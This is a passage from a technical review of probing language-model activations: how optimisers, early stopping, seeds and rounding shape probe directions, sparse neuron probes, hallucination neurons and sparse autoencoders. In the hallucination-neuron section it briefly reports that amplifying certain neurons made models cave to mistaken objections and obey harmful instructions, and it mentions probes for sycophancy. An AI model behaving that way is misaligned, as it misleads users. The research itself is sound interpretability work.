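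The number of texts per step also affects which direction a probe finds. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) trained linear classifiers on ten random points in 50 dimensions. Adam converged to the direction with the largest L∞ margin when each step used all ten points, but to a direction closer to the one with the largest L2 margin when each step used one. They also proved that one-point Adam reaches the L2 limit exactly if the coordinates of each point all have the same absolute value. The squared gradients are then equal across coordinates, so dividing by their running average rescales every weight's update equally and no longer pushes the steps towards equal size. Probes usually train on batches of tens or hundreds of texts, which neither result covers.

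In November 2026, Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed that the bias also depends on how the learning rate changes during training. They analysed a continuous version of full-batch Adam with a learning rate proportional to t^α. For a model whose output scales with the L-th power of its weights, such as a simple network with L layers, the thresholds are 1/L − 1 and 1/L − 1/2. A linear probe without a constant term has L = 1, which gives three cases:

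- If the learning rate decays (α below 0), Adam has the L∞ bias.
- If it is constant or grows no faster than √t (α from 0 to 1/2), Adam has the L∞ bias provided that the gradient settles on a direction with no zero coordinates.
- If it grows faster than √t, the limit depends on the starting weights, and no single margin describes it.

In the last case, large gradients from early in training permanently dominate the running average of squares, so they determine how Adam scales each weight's updates. Hardly anyone trains a probe with a rapidly growing learning rate, so this case matters little for linear probes. But a three-layer network falls into it even with a constant learning rate, so researchers who use MLP probes can't assume that Adam favours a large L∞ margin.

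### The first step

Theorems about limits may be of little use for a probe that trains for only a few hundred steps, but the first step is easier to analyse. With all weights at zero and balanced classes, the gradient of the logistic loss is −δ/4, where δ is the difference between the class means, so gradient descent moves exactly along δ. Both of Adam's running averages contain only this one gradient. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that the ratio that Adam uses to update each weight is then exactly 1 or −1, so Adam moves along sign(δ), the vector of the signs of δ's coordinates.

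In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two directions is

Σ |δⱼ| / (√d ‖δ‖)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of δ. If the coordinates of δ follow a normal distribution with mean 0, this is close to √(2/π), or about 0.80, when d is large. The two optimisers therefore start about 37 degrees apart on the same texts.

The gap between gradient descent and Adam is much wider for a neuron-sparse concept. Suppose the concept changes one neuron out of 4,096, and the means of the other neurons differ only slightly, due only to the choice of training texts. Gradient descent puts nearly all the weight on the right neuron. Adam gives all 4,096 the same absolute weight, so the probe's cosine with the concept's direction falls to about 0.02. Further training may correct this, but evenly spread weights in a briefly trained Adam probe are not evidence that the concept is distributed.

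### Early stopping

Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as an L2 penalty. With squared error and weights that start at zero, the component of the weight vector along a direction of pooled variance v (one of the principal axes of Σₕ) is proportional after t steps to

(1 − (1 − ηv)ᵗ) / v

times the component of δ, where η is the learning rate. Where v is large, this soon settles at 1/v. Where v is close to zero, it is about ηt, so the number of steps limits how much the probe can amplify a quiet direction, just as a penalty limits the amplification to 1/λ.

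In the earlier two-coordinate example of truth and formality, a learning rate of 0.1 gives the following probes.

| Steps | Cosine with δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 98% |
| 50 | 0.81 | 99.5% |

The direction thus moves from the difference of means towards Σ⁻¹δ, and where it ends up depends on when training stops.

Researchers often stop training when the loss on held-out texts starts to rise. Soudry and colleagues show that this loss can rise while the classifier is still improving. If the limiting direction misclassifies even one held-out text, the loss on that text grows as the weights grow, and eventually so does the total. They observed the same pattern in an image network, whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend monitoring the error rate instead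 of the loss.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) used a typical training recipe: Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 256, and at most 100 passes through the data, stopping after ten passes without a lower validation loss. On 8,530 film reviews, this allows at most about 3,400 steps. The probes classified only 74–87% of held-out reviews correctly, so the training reviews may not have been linearly separable. For probes like these, the margin theorems indicate at best the direction in which training pushes the weights.

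### Decoupled weight decay

AdamW, a common variant of Adam, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The two methods are equivalent for plain gradient descent but not for Adam. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if full-batch AdamW converges on a convex loss, such as a linear probe's, it minimises that loss while keeping the absolute value of every weight at or below 1/λ, where λ is the decay setting.

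For the data x = y(2, 1), the lowest loss within this limit is at (1/λ, 1/λ), so AdamW returns the direction (1, 1) for every λ. An L2 penalty gives (2, 1) for every λ. A paper that reports "weight decay 0.01" therefore leaves the objective unclear unless it also names the optimiser.

In short training runs, the decay may have little effect. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, each step shrinks the weights by 0.001%, or about 3% over 3,400 steps. The limit on each weight is 100, but weights move by only about 0.001 per step, so they cannot get near it in that time.

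A single study may use different optimisers for different probes. EleutherAI's *attention probes*, a blog post about probes that learn which tokens to read, describes training these probes with 500 steps of AdamW. The simpler probes used for comparison, which read the last token or an average over tokens, were trained with 2,000 steps of L-BFGS, a method that also estimates the curvature of the loss. Differences between the probes' weights could therefore come partly from the optimiser.

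### Random seeds and rounding errors

A random seed can determine a probe's starting weights and the order of its training texts. Neither affects an L2-penalised probe that has converged, but an unpenalised probe can keep part of its starting weights. Its gradients are weighted sums of the training activations, so gradient descent never changes the part of the weight vector perpendicular to all those activations. With 600 texts in 5,120 dimensions, that part holds about 88% of the squared length of a random start. Under squared error, the final weights therefore depend on the starting weights, as Gunasekar and colleagues point out. Under logistic loss, the rest of the weight vector eventually outgrows the unchanged part, but only logarithmically. Setting the starting weights to zero avoids the problem.

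*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of syntax probes trained with three seeds in each of seven models. The three scores for Qwen3-14B were 1.000, 0.979 and 0.979, while those for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B were 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. All the scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of about 48 examples, so some of these differences come from only a few answers. The scores also don't measure how much the directions changed. All three probes for one Llama model scored 0.625, but their weights could have been quite different.

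Rounding errors also cause variation, because a model can compute slightly different activations for the same text when the number format changes or when it processes more texts at once. Khatri trained 768 probes, a third of them linear, on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each probe under several such configurations. At the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of classifications changed between configurations, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

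In the bfloat16 format, changing the batch size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length. A probe that gives large weights to directions in which the activations vary little could in principle amplify these small errors. It is somewhat reassuring that the errors tended to be smallest along those directions, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the size of the errors and how much the activations varied.

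Probes that read generated text were less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of classifications differed, mainly because rounding had changed the words the model produced. Where the generated tokens differed, 12.9% of classifications changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched. Khatri trained each probe with only one seed, so the experiment can't show whether a new seed would affect the classifications more than rounding does.

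### Measurements on language models

No published study appears to have trained probes on the same language-model activations with different optimisers and compared the resulting directions. The theorems and worked examples show that the optimiser can change the direction a probe finds, but how much it typically does so in practice is unknown.

The closest measurements don't vary the optimiser. Mehrafarin and Konstas refitted their probes on different subsets of the questions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, compares trained weight vectors with the difference of means, which is also the direction of gradient descent's first step. The cosine averaged 0.85 over 28 layers, with values above 0.95 in the earliest layers and a minimum of just over 0.75 near layer 15. The paper treats this as a sign that the probe had not fitted quirks of the training texts.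 However, the cosine would also be high if training had stopped early or a penalty had kept the weights close to δ. The average is also close to the 0.80 expected after a single step of Adam.

A study that did compare optimisers would need more than ordinary cosines. In simulations for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the cosine between two probes' weight vectors was a poor guide to how well one probe would work on the other's data, with an R² between 0.01 and 0.55. A version weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations,

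wᵀΣu / √( (wᵀΣw)(uᵀΣu) )

had an R² of at least 0.96. This quantity is the correlation between the scores that two probes, with weight vectors w and u, give to the test texts. For the data x = y(2, 1), the ordinary cosine between Adam's (1, 1) and coordinate descent's (1, 0) is 0.71, but their scores have a correlation of exactly 1. Two optimisers can therefore produce probes that are interchangeable as classifiers of such texts, even though a count of their nonzero weights, or an intervention along their directions, would give different results.

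## How few neurons are enough to read a concept?

The number of nonzero weights in a probe depends on the penalty and the optimiser, so it is a poor measure of how many neurons a concept needs. A k-sparse probe is instead limited in advance to at most k neurons, and the researcher measures how its accuracy changes with k. The concept is as neuron-sparse as possible if a probe on one neuron is as accurate as a probe on the whole layer, and distributed if accuracy keeps rising up to a thousand neurons.

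### From a whole layer to k neurons

In the founding study of the method, Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 concepts on the seven Pythia models, a family trained on the same data with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Record the activation of every neuron in an MLP layer for each labelled token, or its average over a labelled passage.
2. Score each neuron by how well it indicates the concept, and rank the neurons.
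3. Keep the top k neurons and train a new logistic regression on those alone.
4. Measure the F1 score on held-out texts, repeat for other values of k, and plot the score against k.

Retraining in step 3 matters because the larger probe's weights were fitted to work with neurons that have now been dropped, for example neurons that helped cancel unrelated variation.

Ranking is necessary because there are too many sets of neurons to try them all. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which form about 34 million pairs and 5 × 10²⁶ sets of eight. The simplest method ranks neurons by mean difference, which is a neuron's average activation when the concept is present minus its average when the concept is absent. This is fast, but it scores each neuron separately, so it may select eight near-copies of one neuron, and it misses any neuron useful only for cancelling variation in the others.

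Ranking neurons by their weights in an L1 probe takes the other neurons into account. Adaptive thresholding also lets the weights adjust as neurons are removed. It trains a probe with an elastic-net penalty, keeps the k neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with a smaller k each time.

Provably optimal selection searches for a set of k neurons and proves that no other set of that size fits the training data better. Without such a proof, a low score could mean either that no small set is enough or that the ranking missed one that is. But the proof covered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, and the search often hit its one-minute limit for larger k.

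| Ranking | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Provably optimal | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

These scores are averages over models and concepts, each at its best layer. The comparison leaves out adaptive thresholding, which the study used for its experiments on model size. L1 ranking does worst of the three real methods with one neuron and best with eight. A neuron can have a large weight in a big probe because it corrects for the others, in which case it is of little use alone.

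Eight random neurons score 0.755, so a good score from a few neurons is only weak evidence that they specialise in the concept. The random neurons probably did unusually well, because the study first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences.

### One neuron for French, three for "social security"

Some concepts appear to have a dedicated neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active on nearly all tokens of French text and on few others. They also found one that responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

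They then set single neurons to zero while the model ran. Ablating a French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons that serve the same function, or it may depend less on any explicit marker of French. In either case, one neuron can be enough to read a concept without being the only place where the model stores it.

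It is also hard to prove that a neuron responds only to the concept it seems to detect. The French neuron was active on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons were inactive in comments. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score.

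Two-word phrases gave a different result. For 21 phrases such as "social security", the researchers compared texts ending in the phrase with texts ending in only one of its words. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. On a much larger collection of texts, however, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, which makes them polysemantic. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant".

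Adding up the activations of three polysemantic neurons in the same layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the texts. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 for "social security" and up to 2 for some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. Two-word phrases are well suited to superposition because only one can end at a given token, so the activations for different phrases never add up.

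Gurnee and colleagues also looked for superposition in the model's weights. In a simplified construction, n phrases that never occur together are evenly spaced on a circle in two dimensions, and a ReLU recovers which one is present. Going from 5 phrases to 50 raises the required length of the input weights from 1.2 to 11 and the threshold from 0.45 to 126. In the model, large input weights combined with high thresholds were much more common in the first quarter of the layers than in later ones. This fits the idea that early layers combine tokens into a large vocabulary of phrases. However, the construction describes compressed storage rather than neurons, and something else could produce the same weights.

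For some concepts, no small set of neurons was enough. Accuracy at separating true from false factual statements kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The usual first filter kept only that many neurons, so the concept may be spread over more. The researchers suspect that the probe detected that a completion was unlikely rather than false. The result is still compatible with Marks and Tegmark's finding that a single direction separates true from false statements, because one direction can involve a thousand neurons.

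### The mixed effect of model size

To study the effect of model size, Gurnee and colleagues reduced k, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 to 1 in each model. On average, concepts could be read from fewer neurons in larger models, but the trend depended on the concept. Programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupation, needed fewer neurons as models grew. Parts of speech and two-word phrases needed about the same number at every size, and some simple properties of the text needed the fewest in the smallest models.

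They propose two mechanisms with opposite effects on the number of neurons a probe needs. A larger model can learn rarer concepts and dedicate a neuron to some of them, but it can also divide one broad concept among several narrower neurons. For example, a small model might have a single neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis in online posts. A probe for "capitals" then needs more neurons in the large model, even though each neuron has a clearer meaning.

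All seven models share a design and a training set, and the largest is small by current standards, so the average trend may not continue in frontier models.

### Superposition or a composite concept?

If a probe does badly with one neuron and well with three, the concept may be in superposition, or the label may combine several simpler concepts, each with its own neuron.

"Athlete", for example, could be a union of neurons for different sports. This is fairly easy to recognise because each athlete should activate only one of the neurons, whereas "social security" activates all three of its neurons at once. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that separated kinds of athlete. On other texts, most of these neurons responded to anything about the sport, and the one for ice hockey seemed to respond to Canada.

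An intersection of concepts is harder to recognise because it produces the same pattern of activity on the labelled texts as superposition does. A model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. No single neuron would be enough to identify the concept, but all three would be active together, and a probe with k = 3 would do well.

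To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to examine what else activates each neuron. In an intersection, the football neuron should also respond to male footballers and match reports, while a neuron in superposition responds to unrelated things. However, deciding whether texts are related is partly a matter of judgement, and a neuron that also responds to a rare second concept can seem to respond to only one.

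Measuring precision and recall separately can help show how a neuron's concept differs from the label. Precision is the share of flagged examples that have the concept, and recall is the share of examples with the concept that the probe flags. In the study, one neuron found by probing for passive verbs had high recall but low precision. It responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions, so its concept was broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron represents only part of the labelled concept.

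### Comparing neurons with random directions

Even a concept that has nothing to do with individual neurons will correlate with some of them. To check whether neurons are better than arbitrary directions, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate was a random weighted sum of all the neurons. They then trained single-coordinate probes for the two-word phrases on the original and transformed activations from layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, and compared the 50 best coordinates in each.

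The neurons did better than the random coordinates. For most phrases, one to five neurons stood out, but the rest of the best 50 also scored well. Phrases therefore correspond to individual neurons to some extent, but they are represented by more neurons than a probe needs to detect them.

The matrix had independent random entries, so it was not strictly a rotation and also distorted lengths and angles. This matters little for single-coordinate probes, because each new coordinate is still a projection onto a random direction, and stretching it doesn't change how well a probe can separate the classes. A more serious limitation is that the control covered only phrases, so it doesn't show the same alignment for French or for facts about people.

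A comparison in a larger model supports the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are" after a subject. They estimated each neuron's effect on the choice, kept the most important neurons, and replaced the rest with their average values. They did the same with the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which has no privileged basis. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than output coordinates to get the same effect, although a layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates.

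With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons almost fully preserved the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating them almost eliminated it. This total counts the same neuron separately at each token position. The sentences followed four fixed templates, so a wider range of sentences might require more neurons.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Recent studies have applied sparse probes to broader behaviour. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. They asked each of six models trivia questions, repeating each question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's share of the MLP block's output while the model produced the answer, trained an L1 probe on these shares, and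 kept the neurons with positive weights.

The probes kept between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand, which is about 9 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 35 in Gemma-3-4B. On new trivia answers, they were 70–84% accurate, compared with 56–68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron probes on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, the Llama-3.1-8B probe was only 43% accurate, which is worse than both chance and the random-neuron probe (51%).

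The comparison with random neurons shows that the selection helped, but other neurons might also have worked. The comparison also doesn't show that the number of selected neurons is a property of the model. That number depends on the penalty, which the researchers chose to balance the probe's accuracy against the model's performance with those neurons suppressed.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to mistaken objections and obey harmful instructions, though the increase was not steady in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general. If so, "hallucination" is a better description of the data used to find the neurons than of their function.

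Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with a single label for each whole response. Between 2 and 9 neurons were enough to predict hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.74–0.81 on trivia and 0.61–0.63 on general web questions. They then tested whether these were the only suitable neurons in Gemma 3 4B:

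| Questions | Neurons selected | Closely correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled datasets (Jaccard index) | Also among the top L2 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Web | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with another neuron, and only three were also among the neurons with the largest weights in an L2 probe. One would expect this when an L1 penalty picks representatives from groups of similar neurons. A few neurons are enough to read the signal, but many different small sets would work.

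The causal evidence in this study is weak. Setting nine neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while doing the same to random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a difference of only about one percentage point. The drop is also unexpected, because suppressing neurons that cause hallucination should raise accuracy. This may be because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including those that predict correct answers.

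Researchers disagree about whether the same neurons work for other subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained L1 probes on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' average AUROC was 0.783 on the task they were trained on and only 0.563 on the others. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that different neurons are responsible for hallucination in different domains. But their tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code, and they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. Misjudging a headline and inventing a fact may have little in common, so the probes could have transferred poorly because the label covered different kinds of error.

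Their lists of neurons were also unstable. Between training runs with different random seeds, the Jaccard index averaged 0.467, so two lists of ten neurons would share six or seven. Vaddi and Vaddi treat this overlap as a sign of genuine signal, and it is far more than chance would produce, but about a third of each list still changes with the random seed.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses the same approach to select neurons for two other traits, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and repetitive text. It trains an L1 probe with C = 1 and keeps the neurons with positive weights. Because C is fixed, the number of neurons selected depends partly on the number of training examples.

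### Small groups of neurons that a model depends on

A stricter test is whether the model still works without the other neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 neurons for addition in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B by how closely their output weights matched the directions that carry the result. With all the other neurons in that layer set to zero and the other layers left intact, the model still answered 86% of addition problems correctly, compared with 95% normally. Its errors with larger numbers suggest that the list of 28 is incomplete.

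In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched the same model for such groups without choosing a concept in advance. They estimated which neurons most affected the next token in each of ten million texts, and grouped neurons that were often important in the same texts. On new texts, they tested whether removing a group changed the prediction, and whether the prediction stayed the same when they kept the group but removed nearly all other neurons in the same layers. They always kept a few neurons that are important for a large share of texts.

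One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Ablating these six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word, which averaged 0.57, by 0.42 on average. Removing almost all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, but keeping the six and four of the neurons that are always important, changed it by only 0.08.

The six neurons are partly interchangeable. The researchers measured changes in the prediction by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities of all next tokens stay the same. With the other neurons in those layers removed, they obtained these averages:

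| Neurons kept from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| The strongest neuron only | 0.68 |
| All except the strongest | 0.06–0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore have suggested that none of the six mattered. The same redundancy could explain why the French neuron had so little effect in the largest Pythia model. But not every group is redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

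Groups of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. Groups of at most 16 neurons did so on 6.7%. Most of the groups handled common phrases or made particular tokens less likely, and topics such as football accounted for only 3% of the texts covered. Shilov and colleagues note that their search may have missed groups, so the true share could be higher than 10.3%. But their clearest cases concern the choice of the next word and provide little evidence about abstract concepts such as truth.

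### Directions of high and low variance

Using principal components is one way to avoid depending on the choice of axes. These are the directions along which the activations vary most, second most, and so on, so they rotate with the activations.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, ran a similar analysis on the vectors that the last layer uses to score each possible next token. They found the directions along which these vectors vary most and least, then measured how 27 concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, spread over these directions in 17 models. Each concept's direction was the average difference between the final-layer activations of paired words.

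Concepts lie mostly along directions in which the output vectors vary little. If directions are added in order of variance, starting with the largest, they must account for 93% of the total variance, on average, to capture half of a concept's squared length. For a random direction, the figure is 76%. The size of the effect differed between models, and Llama-3.2-3B showed none by this measure. Linear probes and features from sparse autoencoders showed the same tendency in the models where Acharya and colleagues tested them, so it doesn't result only from subtracting one word's activation from another's.

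These directions describe how the output vectors vary, and activations can vary differently. In activations, by contrast, the directions for concepts had high variance in the experiment with "Alice" and "not" and in most of Jiang's models and tasks. However, those datasets were narrow, so the concept was one of the few things that varied. None of these studies measured how many components are enough to read a concept.

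### Why some residual-stream coordinates are special

Researchers detect the residual stream's few extreme coordinates by measuring an activation's kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of its coordinates after standardising them to mean 0 and variance 1. If concepts point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In an activation with 1,280 coordinates, just one coordinate 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis to about 74.

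Elhage and colleagues used this measure to trace where the extreme values come from. In one model, they inserted the same random rotation between the residual stream and every layer. The extreme values then appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, but not in the stream. When each layer had a different rotation, the extreme values nearly disappeared. So the special axes are those in which the model stores its weights, and they become prominent only when many layers share them. This fits the researchers' suspicion that Adam is the cause.

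Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in a LessWrong post by changing the optimiser. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which treats all directions alike. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above 3, the value for a normal distribution. With SGD, it stayed at about 3, although the model needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

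This is strong evidence that Adam causes the extreme values in that model, but it comes from a single small model, and large ones may have other causes. It is weaker evidence that Adam aligns concepts with coordinates. Kurtosis measures only how extreme a few coordinates are, and in larger models those coordinates mainly help predict frequent tokens. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that features from sparse autoencoders align with the extreme coordinates, but give no figures.

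Adam also seems to benefit from the ordinary axes. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that it trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. But the models with rotations built into the residual stream trained as well as usual, possibly because those rotations mixed only the stream's coordinates, while rotating the parameter space can also mix unrelated weights.

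Ranking residual-stream coordinates by the raw difference between their class means can select poor ones for a sparse probe. A coordinate with values 20 times as large as the others can rank first even if it separates the classes poorly. Standardising the activations before ranking avoids this.

Evidence on newer optimisers is thin. A commenter on the post by Caples and Neuhaus says that AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam, should have the same effect as Adam because it also rescales each weight separately. Muon instead adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and does not favour particular coordinates. By the same argument, models trained with Muon should have less extreme values, unless the training recipe still uses Adam for other parameters, such as the token vectors.

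## Are concepts sparse in the features that sparse autoencoders learn?

A concept spread over a thousand neurons may still be sparse in a different set of directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, without labels. If concepts are sparse in some dictionary and an SAE has found it, a probe that reads one or a few SAE features should be about as accurate as a probe on the whole activation. In several large tests in 2025, the probes on SAE features were less accurate. Researchers disagree about whether this is because concepts are not sparse in this way or because the SAEs did not find the right dictionary.

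### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list f of feature values, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the two parts as

f = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The nonlinear function σ sets low values to exactly zero, so only some features are active for any one token. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by that feature's value. The list f is much longer than h. For Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 coordinates, public SAEs have between about 16,000 and a million features.

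Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and S penalises active features. Early SAEs used the L1 norm of f for S. JumpReLU SAEs use the number of active features, called L0, while TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values. The objective favours any set of directions that reconstructs activations accurately from a few features at a time, whether or not those directions correspond to concepts.

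Each feature has two directions, one in the encoder for reading it and one in the decoder for writing it. They differ in the same way as a probe's weight vector and its activation pattern. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore take the decoder's direction as the feature's representation. They also describe an SAE as a set of linear probes with unknown labels.

### When would a feature be a concept?

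Ideally, each feature would represent one concept and each concept would have one feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that this requires a dictionary of the right size. If it has too few features, some concepts are missing or several share a feature. If it has too many, some features never activate or duplicate others. Nobody knows the right size for a real model.

Dictionary-sparsity is a weaker condition, because it allows a concept to use a few features. The natural test is a k-sparse probe on SAE features instead of neurons, though some features will predict well by chance, as some neurons do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which core components kept their random starting values throughout training. The accuracy of probes on the best single feature differed by only 0.001 to 0.07 between the two, so one accurate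 feature is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the concept.

### How many features can an activation hold?

For SAEs to work, activations must have room for a large dictionary, and an encoder must be able to read it. Garg and colleagues treat these as separate hypotheses, linear representation and linear accessibility. In their notation, the activation is h = Σ zᵢaᵢ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ its representation vector, and a probe vector bᵢ must recover zᵢ to within some error ε. The probe's reading is

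bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and is the interference. If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, the interference stays below ε as long as every product bᵢ·aⱼ is below ε/k.

Random directions satisfy this condition when there are enough dimensions. Their typical overlap shrinks as 1/√d, so keeping the overlaps among m features below ε/k takes about k² log m / ε² dimensions. The k² arises because doubling the number of active features halves the overlap that each pair can have, and halving the overlap takes four times as many dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better. Up to a factor that depends on ε, any linear readout needs at least

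(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

dimensions. A nonlinear decoder gets by with about k log(m/k) because it can search for the sparsest combination of features that reproduces the activation.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the two formulas to a million features, of which 100 are active at once. Nonlinear recovery would need about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical model has 4,096. Such a model could represent every feature, but linear probes could not recover all of them. However, the theorem does not cover this example. It applies only to errors above √5·k^(3/2)/√m, where k is the number of active features and m is the total number. That threshold is 2.2 in this example, but a probe that always returned 0 would be wrong by at most 1. With 10 active features, the threshold falls to 0.07, and the formula for linear recovery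 gives a minimum of only about 500 dimensions.

The bounds also require every feature to be read correctly in every possible combination. Getting one probe to work on typical texts may take far fewer dimensions.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and a nonlinear activation function to a linear probe does not greatly increase the number of features it can recover. An ordinary SAE encoder has this form, so it should have roughly the same limits as linear probes.

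The representation vectors of different features need not be perpendicular, as with "cat" and "happy" earlier. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction and each is almost perpendicular to its feature's probe vector, yet the readout is still accurate. This works only if the vectors are long. When all of them have a length close to 1, each feature's probe vector and representation vector must point in nearly the same direction.

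Whether language models use such a large dictionary, and whether SAEs find it, are empirical questions.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation at the last token and encoded it with a public SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on them. They compared this with five methods that used the raw activation: L2-penalised logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and an MLP.

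To keep SAEs that scored well by chance from distorting the comparison, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset. They did this first with SAE probes among the candidates and then without them, and compared the test scores of the chosen methods. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

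This was unsurprising, because an ordinary probe already works well when good data are plentiful. A small set of meaningful features should be most useful when the data are poor, since it makes a probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the data worse in four ways.

| Difficulty | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from including SAE probes |
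| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain from including SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Altered test texts for 8 tasks | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

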